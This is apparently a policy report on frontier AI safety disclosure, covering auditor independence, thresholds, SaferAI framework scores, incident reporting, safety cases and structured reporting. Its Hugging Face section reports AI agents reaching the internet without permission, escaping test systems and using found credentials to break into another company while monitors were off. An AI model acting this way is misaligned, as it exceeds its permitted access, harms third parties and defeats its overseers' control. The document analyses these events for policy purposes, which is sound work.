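Compulsory audits could still disappoint. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed audit system could do more to protect AI companies than people. A company might, for example, answer a complaint about its internal models by pointing to a clean audit of a public one. Stating the assurance level and scope on the first page of every audit report would make this harder.

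### Who pays the auditor

Illinois will let each developer choose and pay its own auditor, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues consider that condition necessary but not sufficient. An auditor may still expect to lose next year's contract, or its access to the company, if it writes a harsh report.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors avoid depending on any one client for much of their income. Other professions limit a single client's share to about 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. If an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million, a firm with a 10% limit would need at least $10 million a year in fees to take on one such client. There are so few frontier developers that the limit may have to be higher, unless auditors also do other work. Brundage and colleagues also want lead auditors to own no shares in the company they audit, and they want an oversight body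 that can inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit.

Outside evaluators can still depend on a developer when they work without a fee. METR took no money from Anthropic for its eleven-week study, but used free access to Anthropic's models for the data analysis. The Next Web reports that METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. METR did that analysis with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The credits may not have influenced METR's findings, but a company that can decline to supply them has some control over how thorough the next investigation is.

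A public body could weaken the financial tie between developers and auditors by collecting fees from developers and assigning the auditors itself. This wouldn't increase the number of qualified people, many of whom move between the companies and the organisations that study them. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI and another writer has joined the California office that receives the developers' confidential reports. Long waiting periods between such jobs would protect auditors' independence but leave even fewer people available. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it.

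## Actionability and the link from evidence to consequence

METR's reviewers concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. How much that finding matters depends on what Anthropic has promised to do once a model crosses the threshold, and on whether anyone outside the company can act if Anthropic does nothing.

A disclosure is actionable if it meets three conditions. The reported result must relate to a stated threshold, so that readers know what the result means. The threshold must have a stated consequence, such as stronger safeguards or a delayed release. And some reader must have the power and time to respond, in case the developer doesn't follow through or has promised too little.

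GPT-6 Astra is an example of a safety threshold leading to a consequence. OpenAI delayed the model after it reached the company's Critical level for hacking during safety tests, according to Axios reporting cited in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*.

A worrying test result doesn't trigger any response if the developer's framework sets no threshold. xAI's draft framework set specific limits on dangerous abilities, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them in hacking tests. The final framework, published the following month, left out those limits, so the same scores no longer exceeded any limit. Google DeepMind's framework has thresholds for misuse, but it only lists safeguards that the company's response "may include", so someone who learns that a model has crossed a threshold still can't predict what the company will do.

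A reader may be unable to enforce a disclosure even if it states a clear threshold and consequence. The Midas Project could argue that OpenAI had broken its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but only California's attorney general could sue under SB 53. A reader with strong powers can act even when the disclosure states no consequence. The EU's AI Office, for example, can restrict a dangerous model even if its developer has promised nothing.

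### What twelve developers have promised

The most detailed evidence on thresholds and consequences comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Six researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, read the frameworks of 12 developers that had made the Seoul commitments. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. One researcher scored how developers identify, analyse and reduce risks, another scored their governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary detail. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than commitments such as "we will".

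The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. A developer that copied the best practice any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
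| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Thresholds and promises to pause count towards the score for analysing and evaluating risks, where even the imaginary developer would get only 39%. Eight of the 12 developers scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds, often because they used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". OpenAI did better, with a threshold for AI self-improvement of a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

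The promised consequences were just as vague. No developer scored more than 10% for setting measurable standards that its safeguards must meet. Four developers tied for the best score on pausing, at 50%. One of them, OpenAI, promised to halt development at its Critical threshold but didn't address withdrawing a model already in use. Another, xAI, wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

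Ten of the 12 frameworks scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to develop or release a model. So the frameworks describe the decision procedure much better than the measurements that should inform it. Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments make it hard to predict a company's decisions, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or tell whether it kept those commitments.

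There are reasons to be cautious about the percentages. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational, and they read only the frameworks, so a company with good but unpublished practices would score badly. They also gave credit for having a threshold even if it was far too high. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Some of the frameworks, including Anthropic's, have since changed. The finding about vague wording is more reliable than the scores because the researchers published the passages behind all 780 of their judgements.

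### A vague commitment made testable

In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use) "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". It is hard to imagine evidence that Google DeepMind had broken this commitment, since it could always reply that it hadn't deemed an update necessary.

A testable version might read as follows, with invented numbers:

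*Each month, a qualified outside team will make 1,000 attempts to get prohibited biological help from the released model. If more than 10 attempts succeed, the head of safety will restrict the affected abilities within three days, and the company will publish a revised safety case within 30 days.*

Now an auditor can count the successes and check the dates. A regulator knows when to expect a change, and a campaigner can complain if no new safety case has appeared after 30 days.

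The number of attempts matters as well as the limit. If the true success rate is 2%, twice the limit, 1,000 independent attempts would trigger the commitment about 99% of the time. With only 100 attempts and one success allowed, the company would miss the same problem about 40% of the time. The company could also hire weak testers, so the full commitment should specify their qualifications and how long they have. A 1% limit may be far too lenient for a danger where a single success could be disastrous, but outsiders can at least dispute it when the number is stated.

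OpenAI made a fairly testable commitment after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that staff who receive one of the company's most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor with the alert logs could check every case, but the public can't. OpenAI would also need to define "most severe" for the rule to bind it tightly.

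### Deciding what a result means before the test

STREAM recommends that developers explain which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. They should do this before running the test, because once they know the score, they can usually find a reason to dismiss it.

Suppose a developer runs four independent tests on a dangerous model, and each has a 70% chance of detecting the danger. All four will detect it only 24% of the time (0.7⁴), so in the other 76% of cases at least one result will be falsely reassuring. If the developer can decide afterwards which test matters most, it can emphasise that result. It may do so sincerely, since every test has real flaws and people look harder for flaws in results they don't like.

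OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports four tests of whether its models could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Results on three of them exceeded what OpenAI calls "indicative" thresholds, though it said two of those three tests may have become saturated. OpenAI still treated the models as High risk, as a precaution, and wrote that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

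That was a cautious decision, but a reader can check such decisions more easily if the developer has stated beforehand how many of the four results would be enough. A developer could likewise state beforehand the score at which it will consider a test saturated and stop relying on it, and name the test that will replace it.

Many results will neither confirm a danger nor rule it out, and developers need to state what they will do in those cases too. For instance, a developer could promise to run a study with human participants before release whenever its automated tests disagree. If publishing the scoring plan would reveal something dangerous, the developer can give a dated copy to an auditor instead. It can still change the plan when a test turns out to be broken, as long as it reports the original plan and the reason for the change.

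### Who can respond, and when

Readers differ both in what they can do and in whether a report reaches them early enough.

| Reader | What it receives before release | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Usually nothing, since system cards come out at release | Publicise problems, complain, stop using the product, or sue under general laws |
| California | Summaries of the developer's assessments of risk from internal use, typically every three months | Investigate, and seek fines of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53; seek court orders under other laws |
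| EU AI Office | The safety framework; the Model Report by the day the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later | Demand documents, test the model, restrict it, and fine the developer up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US federal government | Mostly what developers agree to share | Press developers to limit a release; investigate under general laws |

The AI Office has the clearest legal power to stop a model, but it may get the final Model Report three weeks after people have started using the model. It could still restrict the model then, but that would be more disruptive than delaying the release. Restriction also wouldn't help if the developer had published the weights, because people would already have copies.

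California gets some information earlier, since a model used in-house may appear in a confidential summary months before release. But SB 53 doesn't let the state block a release, even if the summary reports a serious danger. The attorney general can seek a fine if the company has broken its framework or made a false statement. That power is of little use against a company that reports the danger honestly and whose framework doesn't commit it to act.

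The federal government has no frontier AI statute but can still have considerable influence. When thezvi's *GPT-5.6* reviewed that model's system card, only people approved by the White House could use the model. The public had the card before general release, which is unusual, but the White House decided who had access. No federal statute specifies which test results should lead to such a limit, so a reader of the card couldn't have predicted when the limit would end. Federal agencies can also investigate after a release. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

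Civil society groups can't enforce SB 53, but they can sue under other laws. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under California's general law against unfair business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order rather than money. If the groups win, they will have a power to respond that the transparency laws didn't give them. But the complaint's opening pages rely on news reports of what AI agents have already done, including an attempt to hack a university library, and those reports came too late to prevent the harms.

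### Forecasts of higher risk tiers

The EU Code of Practice requires a forecast that can reach a regulator before the dangerous model exists. Signatories must define risk tiers based on what a model can do, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainty. The estimate belongs in the safety framework, so the AI Office doesn't have to wait for a Model Report to see it.

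If a developer forecast that a model would probably reach the next tier by March, the AI Office could hire specialists and prepare its own tests in January. It could also ask whether the safeguards for that tier would be ready in time. A forecast of "between 2027 and 2032" would comply with the Code but would be too broad to plan around.

The AI Office can also check forecasts against events. Suppose a developer gives each of ten independent milestones a 20% chance of happening within a year, and six of them happen. If the forecasts were right, the chance of six or more would be under 1%, so the developer has probably been underestimating its progress. The AI Office would then have good reason to act earlier than the next forecast suggests.

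Such warnings matter because a reassuring rating can go out of date quickly. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI published its decision to rate the GPT-5.6 models High for hacking, one level below Critical. Less than seven weeks later, it wrote that its Astra-class models might have Critical hacking abilities. Someone deciding in July how urgently to prepare for such a model would have learned more from a good forecast than from the rating. But the public may see only a summary of a framework, so most outsiders can't tell what a developer has forecast or how accurate the forecast was.

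### What readers could have foreseen about Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face is a hard case for safety disclosure because OpenAI had published a long and fairly candid system card the day before its agents found the passwords and keys they used to break in. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's August account.

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
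| Late May | An agent in training reached the internet without permission, and a team noticed such activity | – |
| July 5 | Staff opened a security incident after agents had overloaded an internal system | – |
| July 8 | Agents regained internet access after staff rebuilt the system | – |
| July 9 | OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 system card | GPT-5.6 was High for hacking, not Critical |
| July 10–13 | Agents found Hugging Face credentials and broke in | – |
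| July 16 | – | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion |
| July 20 | Staff connected the intrusion to OpenAI's models | OpenAI described a separate escape by another unreleased model |
| July 21 | – | OpenAI disclosed its role |

A careful reader could have foreseen some of the danger by combining findings in the system card. OpenAI called the models a meaningful step up in hacking ability and warned that its tests showed only a lower bound on what they could do. It also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what users had asked for, although this was still rare.

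But the reader couldn't have known about the model that did most of the damage, an internal research model that had no system card because OpenAI never meant to release it. In its first post about the breach, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off because the test was meant to measure hacking ability. Its August account adds that the monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on those tests either. The GPT-5.6 card describes many layers of safeguards for customers, and a reader could easily have assumed that something similar protected everyone else from OpenAI's experiments.

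The card also said that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra couldn't carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves in OpenAI's tests. The internal model led the attack in the breach and Sol played a smaller part, so the breach doesn't prove this false. But a system card's claims apply only to the models it covers, and the public had no document about the most dangerous model OpenAI was running.

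California's law, SB 53, exists partly to fill this gap, but it didn't require OpenAI to report the breach to the state. Officials said the breach didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law covers a loss of control that injures someone, for instance, and nobody seems to have been hurt. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

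The state acted anyway, using older laws. By November 17, four months after the breach, Attorney General Rob Bonta had sued OpenAI, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses the company of misleading the public about how careful its testing was. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it gave investigators little beyond public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations yet. Even if they are true, the attack was foreseeable to people who knew how OpenAI ran its tests, and outsiders didn't know that.

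The 14-day deadline that Delaney and colleagues propose for reporting serious incidents with internal models could have given a regulator an earlier warning. OpenAI dates the first unintended internet access to May 26. If it had recognised the significance at once, it would have had to report the incident by June 9, a month before the break-in. But a deadline does little if the company doesn't notice what it has to report, and the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know that agents had been communicating through the system they overloaded.

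That is why the trigger should be something staff can recognise without understanding its full meaning. For example, a rule could require the developer to stop a test if the model reaches the internet without permission, and to tell the state within 72 hours. This would connect a simple observation to an immediate consequence and to a reader with some power. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, so those monitors and the 30-minute pause rule together might have prevented the attack.

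GovAI recommends extending reporting duties to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, with independent investigations of the serious ones. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, now wants it strengthened. The main difficulty with broader reporting is the number of reports. A state office could probably read 80 short reports from one company, but the civil society groups' complaint mentions press reports that developers were investigating thousands of such events. If developers had to report every blocked attempt to reach a website, officials might miss a serious one. Developers could report serious events individually and minor ones as monthly totals, with the state deciding which events count as serious.

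### The case for flexible wording

Developers have some good reasons for writing cautiously. Nobody knows exactly which test score indicates that a model is dangerous, and a threshold set this year may rely on a test that is useless next year. A firm promise to pause can also pressure staff to conclude that a model is safe, as Karnofsky said of Anthropic's old policy. A company that stops at a fixed threshold may lose ground to a less careful rival. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge much of this, and think flexible language suits a framework meant to help a company learn.

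SB 53 now makes a safety framework binding on its developer, but regulators can't enforce a promise to act "as appropriate". Because developers can be fined for breaking their commitments, they have an incentive to write vague ones. Legislators could weaken that incentive by requiring every framework to state a trigger, an action and a deadline for each major risk, while letting the developer choose them.

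The argument that the science is young also applies to only part of a framework. It explains why developers struggle to set risk thresholds, where a framework combining every developer's best practices would still score only 39%, but not why the median score on governance is 20%. The combined score for governance is 75%, and companies can borrow practices from banks and nuclear plants. A developer doesn't need new science to appoint a risk officer or say how often it will test its models. For example, Naver, a South Korean company, commits to testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, whichever comes first.

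When the science is unsettled, a developer can still make a firm commitment that allows for exceptions and revision. It could promise to delay releasing any model that scores above a certain level unless its board publishes a reason for going ahead. If it worries about a less careful rival, it could specify what action by that rival would free it from the promise. It could also set an expiry date for any number it doubts, so that it must openly renew or replace the number instead of relying on wording too vague to ever need changing.

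## Structured fields or narrative argument

Structured reporting puts information into defined fields, so that readers can compare reports or have a machine read them. Narrative reporting is free prose, in which the author chooses the order and emphasis. Most disclosures fall between the two. A threshold, a deadline or a test score fits easily into a field, but a developer's reasons for trusting the score usually don't.

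| Form | Example | What the author controls |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable data | The tagged financial statements that US companies file | The values, and sometimes extra fields |
| Fixed form | STREAM's fill-in-the-blank sentences | Short answers |
| Questionnaire | The OECD's seven sections on company practices | The length and detail of each answer |
| Structured argument | A safety case | The claims and evidence, but not the need to connect them |
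| Free essay | Anthropic's 14,000-word account of version 3.0 of its policy | Everything |

System cards are mostly prose and charts, under headings that each developer picks. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined documents for five frontier models and 100 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They counted 947 different section names, and found information about how to use a model under 97 of them. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) at the software company Red Hat want developers to replace much of the human-written text in system cards with machine-readable content. Each known safety hazard would get an identifier, like the numbers that security researchers give to software flaws.

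Structured fields make gaps easy to see. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stated how many times it ran the Virology Capabilities Test on its September 2026 model. A reader has to study the prose closely to notice this, but an empty box labelled "number of runs" would be obvious. Similarly, Anthropic would have had to choose between its two accounts of which version it had tested if there had been a box for the model version.

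Prose is better than structured fields for reporting doubts and surprises. GPT-6 Astra's 0% on the protein-binding test would look reassuring in a field, but in prose OpenAI could explain that the test gave away information about its answers. A form designed in advance probably wouldn't include a field for that problem.

### Evaluation Cards

In June 2026, a research group called the EvalEval Coalition tried to turn the public record of AI testing into structured data. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project of the same name covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results, though it also gives the last figure as 101,955.

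The project combines a shared collection of test results, benchmark descriptions that a language model compiled from papers and websites, and public lists of models. Its software first splits each record into individual results. For example, one record for GPT-4o contained scores on five benchmarks and their average. The software stored six results and marked the average as a summary so that nobody would mistake it for a sixth benchmark. It then matches names, so that "MMLU-Pro" and "mmlu pro" count as the same benchmark, and attaches the benchmark's description to each result. Finally, it flags missing information and conflicting scores. Readers can choose between a technical view and a plain-language summary.

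Ghosh and colleagues measured three large gaps:

- **Test settings.** 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length or the "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are.
- **Benchmark descriptions.** The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the information that the project looks for.
- **Independent results.** Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark.

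In 181 cases, several organisations did report the same measure for the same model, and their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of them. On one mathematics test, GPT-5's score ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% depending on who reported it. Someone who saw only one of those scores would have no reason to doubt it.

But the software may have caused some of the disagreement by matching names wrongly. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, it matched 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks. They acknowledge that confusing two benchmarks could create false conflicts. One of their examples pairs scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two scores may describe different models.

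Missing data are also hard to interpret. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* page lists "Gaps are data" as one of the project's principles. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had reported results, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders' records. Developers may disclose less, but the collection depends on contributions and automatic converters, so a setting could be missing only because nobody copied it from a system card.

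The project doesn't judge whether a score is safe enough, because that depends on the law and on how people will use the model. It gives no grades. Ghosh and colleagues still worry about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents complete paperwork as proof of good testing. A regulator could use the database to find a result that nobody outside the company has repeated, but would need the developer's reasoning to decide whether the result justified releasing the model.

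### Safety cases

A safety case puts that reasoning in a standard form. It is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The practice formally began in the UK nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers often draw the case as a diagram in which each claim branches into the arguments and evidence that support it. They keep it up to date from the start of development until they retire the system.

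Here is a small invented example.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Offering this model on our servers won't give a novice serious help in making a known biological weapon. |
| Argument 1 | The model lacks the ability. Our testers got it to complete only 2 of 40 laboratory-planning tasks. |
| Argument 2 | Our filters would block the help anyway. The same testers got past them in 4 of 1,000 attempts. |
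| Weak step | Both arguments assume that our testers are as good as a real attacker at getting what they want from the model. |

Either argument would be enough to support the claim, but both could fail for the same reason. Suppose a reader thinks each argument has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their failures were independent, the chance that both are wrong would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But if 15 of those 20 percentage points come from the possibility that the testers were much less skilled than an attacker, which would make both arguments fail together, the chance that both are wrong is about 15%. A list of test scores would not show this problem, and readers of a long essay might miss it if the essay discusses the two tests in different chapters.

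Every safety case should state what the developer claims, for which use, and what supports each step, so that readers can ask the same questions of a case that relies on the model's weak abilities and one that relies on strong safeguards. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts evidence into types, including test results, comparisons with other systems, expert judgement and explanations of how a model works internally. Readers can use the type to decide what to check. For test results, they might check how the developer elicited the model's abilities, and for expert judgement, who the experts were and how the developer questioned them. Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research rested mainly on a staff survey, and a diagram of the argument would have made that reliance obvious.

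The safety case format doesn't guarantee a good argument. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to leave out unfavorable evidence, and a neat diagram may make a weak case look rigorous. Safety cases are also much harder to compare than scores, because their arguments may have nothing in common.

### What tagging financial reports changed

Researchers have studied structured fields and narrative argument for longer in company reporting than in AI safety disclosures. In 2009, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring companies to file their financial statements in XBRL, a machine-readable format. Companies label each item with a tag from a dictionary, which had more than 15,000 entries at the start, and can create their own tags if none fits. The SEC hoped this would help small investors catch up with large ones.

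At first, the opposite may have happened. In *Initial evidence on the market impact of the XBRL mandate*, Blankespoor, Miller and White compared companies that had to use the format with others that didn't yet. In the first year, the gap between buying and selling prices widened around the annual reports of companies using XBRL. Dealers widen this gap when they fear trading with someone who knows more. Trading also fell, especially in small trades. These results fit the idea that large investors with better software gained more from the new data, though the study also found signs that the effects faded later.

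Among professional investors, smaller firms gained more from XBRL than large ones. Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim (2018), in *Leveling the playing field between large and small institutions*, used detailed trading records to see how investment firms responded to annual reports. After XBRL was introduced, small firms' responses and their skill at picking shares both increased more than large firms' did. Many large firms already had their own systems for turning reports into data.

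These results are compatible if readers need some expertise before structured data can help them. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite earlier research that found errors in about a quarter of the first XBRL filings. Another study they cite found that 40% of the tags companies invented in early filings were unnecessary, because the dictionary already had equivalents. These problems could easily have misled an amateur. Machine-readable system cards would probably help a small research group more than a member of the public. They might do little for a developer's rivals, which can already analyse the results themselves.

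Tagging also changed what companies disclosed. In *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, Blankespoor (2019) found that companies put more numbers in their footnotes after tagging began. Her explanation is that companies disclose more detail when readers can process it easily. If this applies to frontier developers, a good set of fields could draw out new information as well as organise what they already publish.

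The benefit may be smaller for AI. Investors compare thousands of companies, while a researcher could put a dozen frontier developers' main results in a table by hand. Many AI tests also lack the settled definitions that most financial items have.

### Specific and generic prose

The studies of company prose suggest that its value depends heavily on how specific it is. US companies must describe their main risks in their annual reports, and critics have long complained that the descriptions could apply to almost any company. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured specificity by counting names, places, dates, percentages and sums of money, and dividing by the number of words. A company that names Microsoft as the supplier of its China business scores higher than one that mentions "one supplier" in a "geographic segment".

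Share prices moved more, in either direction, after companies published more specific risk sections. The researchers found no such link in years before these sections were compulsory, which makes it less likely that the measure was just picking out unusual companies.

A bigger price movement shows that investors reacted, but not that they made better decisions. Hope and colleagues' evidence from analysts is more relevant to the quality of decisions. Morgan Stanley analysts estimate a good and a bad outcome for each share, and a wide range between the two should mean that the price is hard to predict. The ranges reliably predicted later surprises only for companies with more specific risk sections.

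Companies that had more to lose from informing their competitors wrote less specific disclosures, and frontier developers have similar worries. Google DeepMind's promise that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" would score zero on this measure of specificity.

Specific text can also reassure people without giving them a good reason. In *Fruitless effort?*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave nonprofessional investors a specific account of how a company managed its risks, a generic account, or none. The specific account made them more favourable towards the company, while the generic one had almost no effect. A second experiment indicated that length did not explain the difference. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* reports experiments in which more detail made people more willing to invest when the text was about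 the causes of a risk, because the risk felt more knowable. The effect was different when the text was about the consequences.

A developer could win trust with a vivid, precise description of its safeguards even if they don't work. Readers also need test results for those safeguards, which are easier to find and compare in structured fields than in a narrative.

### Whether language models can do the reading

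Language models can now read a long system card in minutes. If regulators can use these models to extract any fact they want, developers may not need to fill in forms. Mamirov and colleagues scored the documentation of 50 models this way for less than $3 in total.

Nobody seems to have published a test of how accurately current models read frontier system cards. The closest evidence comes from tests on other documents, mostly with models that are no longer the best available.

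Models assess documents fairly well when the question is clear and the text contains the answer. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) had ten models rate, from 1 to 5, how well 120 extracts from technical documents complied with parts of the EU's AI Act. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was within one point of the legal experts' median rating on 113 extracts. But another language model had written the extracts, and real documents may be messier. In *ES-Trace* (2026), which covers disclosures about code-writing models, a model's score exactly matched a person's 69% of the time, while two people agreed 79% of the time.

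Models do worse on questions of degree. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) of Japan's AI Safety Institute had five models rate the similarity of government and expert documents on AI policy from 0 to 5. The models' ratings differed from those of human experts by one to two points on average, and the results varied considerably by model. These were fairly small or open-weight models, so stronger ones might do better.

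Zhu's study of safety frameworks is the closest match to the task. Two Claude models checked a sample of the coding and agreed with Zhu almost perfectly on which changes were material, scoring 0.94 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On whether the developer had announced a change, fully or partly, they scored only 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The two models agreed more with each other on this question, at 0.79, so a second model may just repeat the first one's reading.

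Models can also be too lenient. In Marino and colleagues' test, o3 mini gave a higher rating than the experts on 54% of the extracts and a lower one on only 2%. Telling a different model, GPT-4o, to be harsh reduced its leniency but made its ratings less accurate overall. A regulator that relied on a lenient model could miss the documents it needed to question.

A worse problem is that a model may fill gaps with invented content. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes a test in which a model sorted the contents of 48 model cards into a standard template. The model invented nothing in the citation field, but it made up content about intended users for 15 of the cards. A field is useful mainly because it shows what the developer left out, and a plausible guess hides the omission. Requiring the model to quote the passage behind each answer would help, because ordinary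 software can check that the quotation appears in the source, as Zhu did for every quotation in the study.

Better models should make fewer of these errors, but no model can find a number that the developer never published. Easy machine reading therefore weakens the case for requiring a particular file format, but has almost no effect on the case for requiring particular content. If every system card stated the number of runs somewhere in its prose, a model could build the table.

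### Short fields with an argument attached

A hybrid report could keep the advantages of both forms. For each important test, the developer would fill in perhaps eight fields: the model version, the safeguards in use, who ran the test and for how long, the number of questions, the number of runs, the score, the human baseline, and the threshold the developer set beforehand. The developer would then write its argument in whatever form it chose, but would have to cite the fields by number and explain any result that counted against its conclusion.

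In the invented safety case, the field for who ran the test would list the same team for both arguments. A reader or a simple program could detect that both depended on that team's skill and look for the paragraph defending it. If there was no such paragraph, the regulator could ask specifically about the team's skill.

Financial reporting has moved toward a hybrid of structured fields and narrative. Since 2018, the SEC has required companies to put XBRL tags inside the readable report instead of in a separate file, so people and machines use the same document. According to the American Accounting Association's *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the iXBRL Adoption*, share prices reflected the information in reports faster after the change. Nobody has run a similar study on system cards, so the case for a hybrid there rests partly on analogy with financial reporting.

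Experience with XBRL also suggests three rules. Developers should enter each number only once in the report's data and have the prose draw on that entry, because separate copies may disagree. They should be able to add fields for new kinds of test, but should have to explain why no existing field fits. They should not be able to leave a field blank, but could mark it "not tested", "tested but withheld" or "not applicable", with a reason, which would avoid the confusion over missing data in Evaluation Cards.

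The fields would still need regular revision, since tests go out of date quickly. They would also add work, though a developer's testing software should already record most of the entries. The greater danger is that developers would focus on filling in the fields and treat the argument as a formality. A regulator could guard against this by asking questions about the argument and using the fields mainly to find its weaknesses.

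Illinois could be the first to try a short list of shared fields, because it will require machine-readable risk summaries from large developers. If each developer chooses its own fields, software will be able to open the summaries but not compare them. Shared fields would make comparison possible, and developers could still write the rest as they liked.

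## Whether standard forms lead to box-ticking

If a state gave every developer the same form, a developer could complete every field without managing its risks any better. This would be box-ticking, which means formally meeting a requirement without providing the conduct or information that lawmakers wanted.

People also use "box-ticking" for other failings that have different causes. Suppose four developers answer a regulator's question about how they elicited a model's hacking abilities.

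| Kind of answer | What the developer writes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Box-ticking | "Our testers completed the full elicitation checklist on May 3." | The testers signed the checklist but skipped most of the methods on it |
| Honest minimal compliance | "Two engineers spent three days on it and tried five prompts." | Exactly that |
| Generic text | "We use a range of state-of-the-art elicitation methods." | It could be almost anything |
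| Selective disclosure | "With extra tools, the model solved 20% of the tasks." | The model also solved 45% after further training, which the developer left out |

The minimal answer is the most useful, although it describes poor work, because it tells a regulator that a low score means little and that more tests may be needed. The generic answer may come from a cautious lawyer, or from a question vague enough for a generic reply to answer fully. The selective answer is specific and true, so a reader would have to know about the other result to see the problem. The box-ticking answer looks the most thorough, and only someone with access to the testers or their records could discover that it is hollow.

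### The argument and its premises

The case against standard forms has four steps:

1. A form lists stand-ins for good risk management, such as having a written test procedure.
2. Developers complete the list as cheaply as they can.
3. Readers reward them for completing it.
4. Developers therefore move effort from managing risk to filling in the form.

Whether an item is only a stand-in depends on its wording. California's SB 53 has developers describe their approach to using outside assessors, but that description is a poor substitute for knowing whether any outsider tested the model. If developers had to name each tester and give the dates of access and the highest score the tester obtained, the answer would be much closer to what a regulator wants to know. Numbers can be stand-ins too. A developer that has to report the hours it spent on elicitation can increase them without doing the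 work more skillfully.

Detailed documentation can take little time to write. In 2022, an employee of the model-sharing site Hugging Face wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports that each card took about 40 minutes and averaged almost 600 words. Nobody could do much new testing in 40 minutes, so a respectable-looking document is weak evidence of careful work.

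But if a form requires a test result, the developer has to run the test, admit that it didn't, or invent a number. Suppose the test costs $200,000 and the maximum fine for a false statement is $1 million, as it is under SB 53. Inventing the number would then cost less on average than running the test, unless the state has at least a 20% chance of catching the lie and winning the full fine. The developer would also risk its reputation, which probably matters more to a company of its size than either sum.

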